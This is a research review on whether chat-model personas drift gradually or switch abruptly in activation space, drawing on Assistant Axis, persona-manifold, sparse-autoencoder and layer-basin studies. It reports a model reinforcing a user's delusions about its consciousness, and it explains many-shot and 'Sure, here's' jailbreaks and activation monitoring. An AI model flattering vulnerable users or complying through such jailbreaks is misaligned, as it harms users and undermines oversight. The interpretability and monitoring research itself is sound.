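# Continuous drift and discrete switching of assistant personas in activation space

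## What a persona is inside a language model, and how drift and switching would differ

A chat model normally speaks as one character, a helpful and careful assistant, but in some conversations the character changes. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user presses Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, about whether it is conscious. The model hedges at first, but by the time the user mentions worried relatives, it answers "You're not losing touch with reality", and it later calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". This change could be drift, in which the character moves through a series of in-between states, or a switch, in which it jumps from the first voice to the second.

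Here, a persona is a recognisable character with fairly stable traits and values that a language model can speak as. The Assistant is the helpful default persona that a chat model learns in training. Drift is a change of persona in many small steps, with intermediate states that an observer could find, while a switch happens in one step, with few or no intermediate states. The difference matters for monitoring models in use. A monitor that reads the model's internal state could raise an alarm some turns before a harmful reply if the persona drifts, but may show nothing unusual until the reply has appeared if the persona switches.

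### Many characters and one default

Given a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process to produce a reply. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from people and fictional characters, so good prediction depends on some representation of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that David wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. A model that can do this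 for David can also do it for other characters, including non-human ones.

A developer can get an assistant from such a model just by formatting the text as a script, with a user's line followed by a cue for a character named "Assistant", which the model then continues. Post-training, the second stage, adjusts the model's parameters on dialogues of this kind to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. After that, the model plays the Assistant by default, but it can still play other characters, such as a pirate, when a user requests one.

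The older of two well-known accounts of this arrangement is the simulator view. Janus (2022), in *Simulators*, compares the network to a law of physics and its characters to the things that move under that law. A character may have goals that the law does not have, and one character can replace another when the scene in the text changes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the model never commits to a single character. The conversation so far is compatible with a distribution of characters, which each exchange narrows. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object without choosing one. The model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so a user who regenerates the final reply will sometimes get a different object that is equally consistent with those answers.

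Marks and colleagues also describe a distribution over characters, but they specify what post-training does to it. In their persona selection model, pre-training supplies a prior distribution over characters the Assistant might be, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each post-training dialogue is then evidence that raises the weight of characters who would have given that reply. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again. This is how they explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts that contain many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies. They do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character in every context, and they leave open how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

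Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which parts of a language model might count as a mind, that the simulator view treats the Assistant as one passing role among a great many, whereas the persona selection model gives it a privileged place. Neither account settles whether the persona drifts or switches. Updating on weak evidence is gradual, but one decisive message can move the distribution over personas most of the way at once. To find out which happens, researchers have to look at the model's activations.

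### Activations, directions and steering

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update and adds it to the list. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. OLMo-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Activation space is the space of all such lists, and each activation is a point in it. Each layer's attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, so something in the second turn of a conversation can affect the tenth. The layer's feedforward network transforms the information already at each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

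A direction is a line in activation space along which some property increases. The usual way to find one is subtraction: average the activations from texts that have the property, average those from texts that lack it, and take the difference. Once a researcher has a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, the projection of an activation *h* on it is a single number, the sum of the products of their entries:

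⟨*h*, *v*⟩ = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

Unlike computing a projection, steering changes the model's activations. It replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where α sets the strength and sign. This tests whether the direction influences behaviour or only correlates with it. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it gave its own name and described itself as a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced a speaker called C-17 who prayed to "the god of the code".

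### The Assistant Axis

The direction in that experiment was the Assistant Axis. To build it, Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, from editor to ghost, wrote five instructions for each, and put 240 questions to the model under every instruction, which makes 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response really played the part. For each role they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the responses that passed, to give one vector per role. The Assistant got the same treatment, with neutral instructions or none. The axis is the difference

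*a* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*

where *a* is the average activation of the default Assistant and the *r*'s are the vectors of the roles that the model played fully. It lies close to the main line of variation among the roles. Lu and colleagues computed it for Qwen, for Google's Gemma 2 27B and for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, none of them a frontier model even at the time.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. The default Assistant's average activation is (5, 4), and three roles have activations of (0, 2) for a pirate, (1, −1) for a ghost and (2, 2) for a detective. The roles average (1, 1). Subtracting this from the Assistant's average gives (4, 3), which has length 5, so the axis scaled to length 1 is (0.8, 0.6). The Assistant's average projects to 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the roles' average projects to 1.4. A new reply with activation (4, 3) projects to 5.0, most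 of the way towards the Assistant. Another, at (1, 3), projects to 2.6, near the roles' average. Steering the first reply by α = −2 moves it to (2.4, 1.8) and lowers its projection to 3.0.

In the same example, an activation at (4, −1) also projects to 2.6, although it is far from (1, 3). The projection measures how far a reply has moved from the Assistant, but not where it has moved to. Lu and colleagues found *angel* and *demon* at a similar distance from the Assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. A model could therefore switch between two quite different characters while its projection stayed the same. The axis is the best single coordinate available for this purpose, but it also depends on which roles went into the average. Lu and colleagues also think it is probably wrong to assume that the Assistant corresponds to a straight line.

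### What drift and switching predict

Two toy equations make the difference between the hypotheses precise. They are illustrations, and nobody has fitted them to a model. Let *x* be the position of the persona, with high values near the Assistant, and let *u* be the push that the conversation exerts, negative when it pushes away. For drift, take

d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *x*

The position settles wherever *x* = *u*. Every push has exactly one resting position, and a slightly stronger push moves it slightly further. For a switch, take

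d*x*/d*t* = *u* + *x* − *x*³

With no push, this system has two resting positions, *x* = 1 (the Assistant, say) and *x* = −1 (some other character), and anything in between moves towards one or the other. If the system starts at 1 and the push away from it grows slowly, the position decreases gradually to about 0.58 as *u* reaches −0.385. The upper resting position then disappears, and the system falls to about −1.15. Easing the push back to −0.3, or even to zero, does not undo the fall, because the lower position is still stable. The system returns only when *u* rises above +0.385. This dependence on the path *u* has taken is called hysteresis.

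| What to measure | Drift | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from turn to turn | Small, in proportion to the change in push | Mostly very small, with one that is far too large for the push behind it |
| Intermediate positions | Common, and stable while the push stays constant | Rare and short-lived |
| Positions of many conversations under the same push | One peak, which moves as the push grows | Two peaks, which trade height as the push grows |
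| Threshold | None in the position | A push at which the old position stops being stable |
| Way back | Retraces the way out | Needs a different push from the way out |

Most of these signs are weaker evidence of switching than they seem. A large step proves little, since users change the subject abruptly and a drifting system would follow them. Lu and colleagues could predict a reply's position on the axis fairly well from the user's latest message alone, so a jump in the projection may only reflect a change of topic. Two peaks can come from a mixture of two kinds of conversation. Hysteresis is much harder to produce by accident, provided that the experimenter applies the same push on the way out and on the way back. But its absence would not rule out switching, because a system can have a very steep threshold and still switch back at the same point where it switched away.

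Averaging over conversations can make switching look like drift. Suppose that ten conversations each fall from 6 to 2 in a single step, one at the first turn, another at the second, and so on. Their average declines in a straight line by 0.4 per turn, although no conversation is ever between 6 and 2. Lu and colleagues plot averages over about a hundred conversations for each topic when they report that the projection falls in therapy-like and philosophical conversations and stays high in coding. Drift would produce a smooth curve of this kind, but so would a hundred conversations that switched abruptly at different turns, and only the individual trajectories can distinguish the two. Each point on such a curve also averages over all the tokens of a reply, which can hide a jump within the reply in the same way.

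In the switch equation, the position moves from 1 to 0.58 before the fall. A monitor with a sensitive enough threshold could detect this movement, unless ordinary variation between replies hides it.

### The coordinate, the probability and the text

So far, "position" has meant a number inside the model. That number affects the probability that the model will behave in a given way, and users see only the resulting text. The same change can be a drift at one of these three levels and a switch at another, so much apparent disagreement between researchers disappears once it is clear which level each one measured.

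A smooth change in the coordinate can produce a sharp change in the probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the model as weighing one concept, such as a persona, against another. It tracks the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an outcome occurs to the probability that it doesn't. Examples in the context and steering both add to the log-odds, and the behaviour changes over where the total crosses zero. Suppose the log-odds that a model answers out of character start at −6, and each message from the user adds 1. The log-odds rise in equal steps, but the probability goes from 0.2 per cent at the start to 12 per cent after four messages, 50 after six, 88 after eight and 99.8 after twelve. Someone who tests behaviour only at the start and after eight messages will report a sudden change of character,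 even though the log-odds plot as a straight line. A threshold in behaviour is therefore poor evidence for separate internal states, because a system without such states also produces one.

Because replies are sampled, a user who regenerated the reply many times after four messages in this example would get the other character about one time in eight. Each reply would still be in one voice or the other, although in real conversations it may be a blend that a judge has to classify. Similarly, in the twenty-questions game of Shanahan and colleagues, the distribution over possible objects narrows gradually, but each draw from it gives one specific object.

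The draw also becomes part of the context for everything after it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain an attack that forces a reply to open with words like "Sure, here's". After a compliant opening, the most likely continuation also complies. A whole reply out of character should affect later text at least as much. One unlucky draw at 12 per cent could therefore add several units to the log-odds at once and leave that conversation in the new persona permanently, while a second conversation with the same user messages stays with the Assistant. The text would then show a lasting switch even though the model responded smoothly to evidence throughout. This feedback from text to context could even produce hysteresis without any mechanism for it inside a single run of the network.

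### Attraction within one pass and attraction across turns

Writers on both drift and switching commonly say that a model "falls into" a character. The literature on attraction covers two processes with very different time scales, and writers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The faster process happens within one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of short prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded each prompt's activation after the first layer, replaced the first with blends of the two, moving from the first to the second in 50 steps, and measured how far the output moved. With dissimilar prompts,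 the output barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again. With near-synonymous endings (a cloud of "mist", a cloud of "dust"), it changed almost in proportion to the blend. The jumps were sharper in larger models and with longer training. Da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measure the same resistance to small changes by angle. They rotate an activation without changing its length and record the smallest rotation that makes the later layers respond strongly.

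Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, explain the flat stretches by layer basins, regions of activation space towards which later layers pull nearby activations within one forward pass. They sent circles of activations through several layers and looked at where neighbouring points ended up closer together and where they spread apart. Activations from real text sat in zones of compression, which are the basins, separated by zones of stretching. In Llama 3 8B Instruct they found two basins along a direction for refusal, one holding the activations of refusals and the other those of ordinary answers. When they pushed only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin, the model refused to explain why the sky is blue, and most of the later tokens landed in the same basin without further steering.

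This is a switch in a behaviour that matters for safety, but not yet a switch of persona, since refusing is something the Assistant does. The refusal presumably lasted because later passes had access to the words already written and, through attention, to the steered activation behind them. The basin itself cannot have sustained it, because every new token starts a new pass. Layer basins do complicate the first of the three levels, because a coordinate can move smoothly at an early layer and jump at a later one, in the same model on the same text. Researchers therefore need to specify the layer when they describe "the internal position".

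The slower process runs over a conversation. An attractor in this sense is a pattern of behaviour that a conversation moves towards over its turns and returns to after a small disturbance. Beckmann and Butlin similarly define a basin in the space of personas as a region that is "privileged", because the model tends to converge on it, and "sticky", because the model resists leaving. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies models whose output becomes their next input, and counts a pattern as an attractor only if it passes four tests. Late in the run, the text must stay in one cluster. It must return to that cluster, or dwell there, more than chance would allow. The result must hold when different software is used to convert the text into coordinates. Nearby runs must converge, or re-enter the cluster after leaving it. The study also measures the dose of disturbing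 text at which half the runs end up in a different cluster, which is a direct measure of stickiness. The tests apply only to the output text, so a model could pass all four without having any layer basin that corresponds to a persona.

By that standard, the best-known example is weak evidence. Lu and colleagues opened one conversation with a message that cast Qwen as a broker of insider information. The projection started far from the Assistant and rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations and advice, and the model eventually refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. They take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", but requests for explanations pull a model towards the Assistant anyway, so a system with no attractor, whose position only followed the latest message, would also have returned. A test that could distinguish the two would need user turns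 after the disturbance that push the model neither towards the Assistant nor away from it.

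## Whether characters lie on a continuum or in separate regions

For a persona to switch, the states between two characters must be rare or unstable. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize that the space of personas divides into regions with natural boundaries, so that roles do not shade gradually into one another. The Assistant would have one region, and a character called Aura might have another. Researchers have looked for such regions by mapping the activations of different characters and by studying how a model's layers treat the space between activations. Clear gaps would be strong evidence for switching, because a persona cannot drift through states that the model never occupies. A continuous map would be weaker evidence for drift, because one user message can still move the model from one end to the other.

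### The map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues made their map from the role vectors they used for the Assistant Axis, each an average of up to 1,200 responses in one role. A judge model sorted the responses into three grades: full role-play, in which the speaker never mentioned being an AI; partial role-play, in which it still identified as an AI but took on some of the character; and refusals or plain answers. They averaged the full and partial responses separately, and left out any role with fewer than ten responses in both grades. A role such as *robot* could therefore supply two vectors, and the 275 roles gave 377 vectors in Llama, 448 in Gemma and 463 in Qwen.

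They then ran a principal component analysis, which subtracts the average of all the vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining variance is greatest, and so on. These directions are called principal components. Although each activation has thousands of dimensions, four components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

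The first component runs from *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end to *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role's vector aligned with this component in each model, and these loadings had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components are less similar across models. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from collective beings such as *swarm* and *hive* to individuals such as *teenager*, with a correlation of 0.89, but in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

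The default Assistant sits almost at one end of the first component but nearer the middle of the next nine. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was within 0.03 of an end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on each of the others. The *generalist*, *interpreter* and *synthesizer* roles have vectors very similar to the Assistant's.

Most of this structure seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues fed the responses of the chat version of Gemma to its base version, which has only been pre-trained, and the first component was almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means an identical direction). We would expect a model trained on many stories to represent a ghost differently from a consultant. The map may therefore describe characters in text generally, not only those the model speaks as.

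The map's components also accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 replies from real chats. The rest probably reflects content and wording, so two activations can lie far apart even when the same character produced both.

None of these results shows whether there are gaps between characters. Principal component analysis uses only the variances and covariances of the vectors, and these can be identical for a continuous spread and for separate clusters. For example, points spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 have a variance of 1, and so does a set with half its points at −1 and half at 1.

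The role vectors are limited evidence here because each is an average over replies. Averaging can hide a gap between characters, just as averaging over conversations can hide a jump. If a weakly worded instruction produces a pirate half the time and the Assistant otherwise, the role's vector falls between the two, where no single reply lies. The judge's grades remove some of these mixtures, but not those within a single grade.

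Averaging can also create a gap where there is none. Beckmann and Butlin note that activations fluctuate within a range from token to token, so a persona occupies a region rather than a single point. If two of these regions overlap broadly, averaging each one still produces two separate points with empty space between them. The list of roles also came from prompting a language model, so an empty area of the map may only mean that nobody asked for a character there. A proper search for gaps would need to examine individual replies to instructions that change in small steps from one character to another.

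### What the model writes between two characters

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, come closer to this because they made models speak from points between personas. Their roughly 2,000 personas were 1,500 short descriptions of people with various professions, backgrounds and values, and 500 literary characters. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) answered 40 questions as each persona, for example what they would do at a networking event where they knew nobody. For each answer, Xu and colleagues took the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona. A persona's position is the average of these differences, which puts the default Assistant at zero.

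Xu and colleagues estimate that the personas fill between 15 and 23 dimensions, and argue that they lie on a curved surface within activation space. A straight line between two personas can leave this surface, just as a straight line from London to Tokyo passes through the Earth. To find routes that stay on the surface, they linked each persona to its nearest neighbours (roughly 80 to 115, depending on the model) and made a link longer if it changed the persona in a locally unusual way. The distance between two personas is the length of the shortest route through this network.

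To test whether these distances reflected behaviour, they asked the personas 150 further questions and formed triplets of one persona, a second that behaved similarly and a third that behaved at least three times as differently. The second should be nearer to the first than the third is. This was true in 65.9 to 68.2 per cent of triplets by network distance and 60.8 to 62.1 per cent by straight-line distance, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The curved map therefore matches behaviour better, but it still gets about a third of the triplets wrong, even though the differences in behaviour are so clear.

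The network also gives some evidence about whether personas form separate regions. If they formed well-separated groups of several hundred, each persona would be linked only to others in its own group, and the network would split into disconnected parts. Xu and colleagues compare network and straight-line distances for 50,000 random pairs in each model, so the network was apparently connected. Smaller separate groups could have gone undetected, because each persona gets its full number of links however far away its neighbours are.

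What they did find is a difference in texture. For two linked personas they computed

1 − *W*/*d*

where *d* is the distance between the two and *W* is the average distance one would have to move the first persona's neighbours to turn them into the second's. The result is positive if the two neighbourhoods are closer together than the personas themselves, and negative if they are further apart. Teachers, doctors and engineers tended towards positive values and formed dense, overlapping clusters. Fictional characters tended towards negative values, each in a rather isolated spot. The contrast remained when Xu and colleagues compared only equally crowded parts of the map. However, they had picked the literary characters partly for rare combinations of traits, so some isolation was to be expected.

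To test in-between points, the researchers chose 200 pairs of personas and marked ten points along both a straight path and a curved path through the network between each pair. At each point, they steered the model with the corresponding vector through at least 20 turns of dialogue. Where the two paths differed most, replies at a given point resembled one another more on the curved path (an average similarity of 0.72 against 0.58 in Llama, with similar gaps in the other models). Three annotators also rated the naturalness of 100 dialogues from 1 to 5. They gave the curved path 3.91 and the straight path 3.18 for the most curved pairs, and 3.72 and 3.65 respectively for the flattest pairs.

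So a model can produce fairly coherent replies from a point between two characters, as long as other characters lie nearby. This counts against the idea that only a handful of personas are stable. It is weaker evidence for a true continuum, because the curved path runs from one known persona to the next. The replies would be just as coherent if the model switched to the nearest familiar character at every point.

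Personality scores taken along the path should show whether characters blend or switch abruptly. If they blend, a trait such as extraversion should move a little towards its final value at each step. Between 63 and 69 per cent of steps went in the right direction on the curved paths, compared with 47 to 52 per cent on the straight ones, which is about what chance would give. But this measure counts only the direction of each step, so a path with one large jump and nine tiny steps could score as well as an even one. Xu and colleagues also report that a separate trait score rose continuously along curved paths but levelled off or oscillated along straight ones. Levelling off is roughly what one would expect if the straight path crossed from one region into another.

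Two features of the design limit what this shows about the Assistant. All the pairs come from the pool of characters, so no path starts from the default persona. Each persona is again a single average, which removes its variation across contexts, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

### A shared core and an immersive mode

A map of averages treats each character as one point. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks each activation into parts using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the dictionary has about 65,000 directions. A direction together with its strength on a given token is called a feature. Features often correspond to something recognisable, such as teaching or a childlike tone, so they can show which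 parts two speakers share.

The study compares three settings. In the first, Gemma answered emotional messages as the Assistant. In the second, it answered them as one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote a story with an emotional character. Danilov and colleagues collected 42,500 samples and examined an early, a middle and a late layer. They kept only features that occurred often, differed between the settings and had a consistent effect on the text when used for steering. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, respectively.

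The Assistant and the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 prominent features at the three layers, while the Assistant and the stories shared 1, 7 and 4. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, fired in at least 99.5 per cent of samples from the Assistant and from each of the four characters. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B, with separately trained autoencoders. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played persona keeps a core of Assistant features and adds others of its own, while a character in a story lacks this core. The number of features common to all five speakers falls with each layer, from 24 at the early layer to nine at the late one.

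The prompts may explain part of this result. In two thirds of the role-play samples, the user's message matched one in the Assistant setting except for a line assigning the role. The story prompts contained no emotional user, so a feature for comforting the user would be absent whichever character was speaking. The steering results partly address this objection, because strengthening the features for the Assistant's habits made role-played characters behave more like the Assistant but, with one exception, had no effect on characters in stories.

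If roles do share a core with the Assistant, the model moves to a related region when it takes on a role. It could get there by adding features one at a time, which would be drift, or by turning on a single feature that brings the others with it. Danilov and colleagues found two features at the early layer, numbers 4360 and 133, that may work in the second way. Strengthening them makes Gemma write from inside a character, with stage directions and literary flourishes, a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing them makes Gemma sound like the Assistant attempting to portray someone. To link this mode to the Assistant Axis, the researchers built a similar direction from the same model. Strengthening the two features moved activations towards the role-played personas and suppressing them moved activations back, in both cases by more than random features with the same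 overlap did.

Whether the mode varies continuously or switches on and off depends on the feature. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature fired at least once and its average peak strength in those samples.

| Speaker | 4360: share of samples | 4360: strength when active | 133: share of samples | 133: strength when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 51.5 | 4.3% | 68.3 |
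| Jane, the teacher | 98.3% | 69.8 | 45.0% | 202.3 |
| Robot | 90.8% | 57.7 | 97.5% | 231.1 |
| Poppy, the dog | 96.7% | 55.3 | 100% | 209.8 |
| Jamy, the janitor | 100% | 63.2 | 100% | 340.6 |
| Story on request | 100% | 85.5 | 100% | 330.8 |
| Story continued from an opening | 20.5% | 44.5 | 100% | 277.6 |

Feature 4360 looks like a switch because it is either nearly always present or nearly always absent when the model answers a user, and its strength varies little. But it fires on only 1 to 3 per cent of tokens, and it is mostly absent when the model continues a story without an explicit request for one. It seems to mark the start of a requested performance more than being in character.

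Feature 133 is a better candidate for that state, since it stays active through continuous stretches of a character's speech. It can be off, but it behaves more like a graded variable than a binary switch. It fires in fewer than half of the samples for Jane, the character whose style is closest to the Assistant's. When it is active, its strength ranges from 68 for the Assistant to 341 for Jamy. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that the mode may be graded and that other features probably contribute to it.

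This type of autoencoder can also make a gradual change look like a switch, because it sets a feature to exactly zero whenever its strength is below a learned threshold. If an activation moved smoothly along the feature's direction, the readings would stay at zero and then jump to a sizeable value. Only the projections on that direction, before the threshold applies, could settle whether feature 4360 is really all or nothing.

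The mode can also appear when nobody has asked for a role. Gemma's feature 133 fired in up to 23 per cent of Assistant samples in which the user expressed stress and up to 16 per cent of those in which the user expressed anger, and in some of these samples Gemma became theatrical. In a small follow-up, Danilov and colleagues had another model play the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 with an emotional opening and 12 with a neutral one. In the emotional conversations, feature 133 was high from the first reply and averaged 72 per cent of its role-play level. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B started at zero, climbed to its role-play level by the fourth turn and stayed there. Both features barely activated in the neutral conversations.

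These curves are only limited evidence that Gemma switches into the mode and Llama drifts into it. The emotional openings had already activated the mode in Gemma's first reply, so its immediate start was close to guaranteed. Llama's gradual rise is an average over 12 conversations, so it may hide sudden jumps at different turns. The feature also doesn't reliably predict behaviour. From three of the openings, Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical.

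### How later layers treat the space between activations

A boundary between characters could be an empty space on a map of activations, or a place where a small change in an activation makes a large difference to what later layers do with it. The experiments on layer basins test for the second kind.

Janiak and colleagues, whose blending experiments introduced the term "stable regions", also visualised these regions in OLMo-7B. They took a two-dimensional slice through the model's activation space after the first layer and coloured each point by how closely the resulting output resembled the outputs from three real activations. The colours blended smoothly in the untrained model, but as training progressed, the slice divided into patches of nearly uniform colour with increasingly sharp borders. The regions seem to correspond to differences in meaning, though the evidence for this is weaker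 than the evidence that the regions exist. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, possibly because these models distinguish even between near-synonyms. Gemma, one of the model families in which researchers have mapped personas, was an exception to the general pattern.

A region in which the output hardly changes suggests that later layers correct small errors. If so, they should suppress random disturbances but let through changes that carry meaning. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests this by comparing pure directions with mixtures. Suppose that a push of size 1 along a direction for wealth, or along one for gender, is just enough to make the later layers respond strongly. For a push with a part *x* along the first direction and a part *y* along the second, the threshold follows the curve

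|*x*|ᵖ + |*y*|ᵖ = 1

If *p* is 2, the curve is a circle and only the total size of the push matters. If *p* is larger, the curve bulges outwards, so an even mixture has to be bigger than a pure push to have the same effect.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent *p* was 2.30 for directions built by subtracting averages, such as the Assistant Axis, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. Directions built by subtraction also had values above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but small, since an even mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent larger at 2.30 than at 2. Imprecise directions may hide a stronger effect, because the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 in a toy network with known features, which corresponds to a push 12 to 15 per cent larger.

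The directions in this experiment represented concepts, human languages and programming languages, but not personas. Later layers might well be especially sensitive to movement along the Assistant Axis too. But their response could still be smooth, so this sensitivity would not imply a barrier between the Assistant and a pirate persona.

Finlayson and colleagues look for barriers directly. The circles that they send through a model's layers start from an activation *x* and change its direction but not its length:

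γ(θ) = ‖*x*‖ (*x̂* cos θ + *u* sin θ)

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of the activation, *x̂* is the activation scaled to length 1, *u* is a direction perpendicular to *x̂*, and θ is the angle. A barrier is a stretch of the circle where the output changes quickly as θ increases, between two basins where it changes slowly.

They then drew circles through pairs of activations from random positions in random documents, using 128 pairs for each of three models. A barrier typically separated the two activations. They also made artificial activations that matched the means and variances of real ones, or the covariances as well, and pairs of these mostly shared a single basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair with a probability between 0.94 and nearly 1, depending on the model and the kind of artificial activation.

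### From layer basins to personas

These barriers separate even randomly chosen activations. A token from a recipe and a token from a court report will usually have a barrier between them, and so, presumably, will two tokens from the Assistant's own replies about cooking and law. A barrier between an Assistant token and a pirate token is therefore weak evidence, by itself, for the natural boundaries in Beckmann and Butlin's hypothesis.

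The existing evidence lacks a comparison within one persona. Suppose an experimenter found barriers in 95 per cent of pairs that joined the Assistant to a pirate. If 94 per cent of pairs within the Assistant's replies also had one, the barriers would not be evidence of a boundary between personas. If the figure within the Assistant were 20 per cent, with the same words and topics in both sets of pairs, the case for a boundary would be strong. The closest existing results come from Janiak and colleagues, who found that the output changed almost in proportion to the blend for near-synonymous prompts. This suggests that barriers can vanish when two contexts are similar enough. Finlayson and colleagues likewise expect a more complicated picture for the same token in slightly different contexts, where activations may lie on a continuous surface. The same word in an Assistant's answer and in a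 pirate's answer to the same question could be such a case.

The basins for refusal and for ordinary answers are better evidence, because here the circle follows a direction with a known meaning and tokens with the same behaviour tend to fall on the same side. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, many tokens in ordinary answers had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal, and many tokens in refusals had one in the opposite direction. Similarly, English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin, and the English one was much larger than the others.

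Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the language basins affect what the model writes. They steered English text towards Chinese, adjusting each push so that the activation landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On text from a source they had not used for tuning, the model then chose a non-Chinese token 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the best fixed push. The improvement is modest, but it supports the view that the basins play a part in the computation.

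Like a persona, a language usually lasts for a whole reply and affects nearly every word. But English and Chinese texts share almost no tokens, while the Assistant and an English-speaking pirate would use mostly the same ones, so there is less reason to expect the layers to separate them. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues also isolated the feedforward layers by removing all of the context except a marker at the start. A persona depends heavily on instructions and earlier turns, so an experiment on personas would have to keep that context.

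## How the Assistant's position changes over simulated conversations

To study how models move between characters, Lu and colleagues tracked three models along the Assistant Axis, turn by turn, through thousands of simulated conversations. In some kinds of conversation, the average position moved steadily away from the Assistant, which they call "persona drift". It is harder to tell from their results whether individual conversations drifted in the narrower sense, through many small steps.

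### Simulated users and four kinds of conversation

The models were again Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Each talked with a more capable model that played the user. Moonshot's Kimi K2, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 alternated in the user role, so that one model's habits would not determine the results.

The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote short backstories for five users, and Kimi K2 generated 20 topics for each user, including the user's mood. One coding user is a Berkeley undergraduate who cannot see why a physics simulation accepts every proposed step and is anxious because a partner is relying on the result. A therapy user is a graduate student who freezes at minor feedback from an adviser. A philosophy user is a media artist who treats conversations with AI as shared world-building.

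Each pairing of a model with a simulated user produced 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long, for a total of 3,600. The model under test had no system prompt (instructions a developer can place before a conversation), and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, then over all the conversations that reached that turn. They dropped turns that fewer than ten conversations reached, and projected the averages onto the axis at a middle layer. Because projection is linear, projecting each reply before averaging would give the same curve.

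In coding and writing conversations, the average position drifted only slightly and stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it moved towards the other end and finished much lower. Lu and colleagues saw this pattern in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices, and Llama moved furthest in philosophical ones.

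Part of the gap between domains appeared at the first turn rather than building up over the conversation. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the first principal component of the role map in place of the Assistant Axis, the therapy and philosophy curves sometimes started low instead of sinking, and some writing curves started low and rose. A low start reflects a change that the user's opening message produced in one step, so a low average for a domain is not by itself evidence of drift.

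To find which messages mattered, the researchers grouped the users' messages by meaning and looked for the groups that came before the highest and lowest projections.

| Messages before replies near the Assistant | Messages before replies far from the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist for testing software | Pressure to reflect on itself, such as the complaint "You're still hedging" |
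| Technical questions, such as whether a correction to a matrix biases the result | Demands for an account of its experience, such as what the air tastes like |
| Editing, such as making a slogan less "buzzwordy" | Requests for a specific authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one |
| Practical how-to questions about a programming set-up | Emotional disclosure, such as hands that shook too much for a pottery class |

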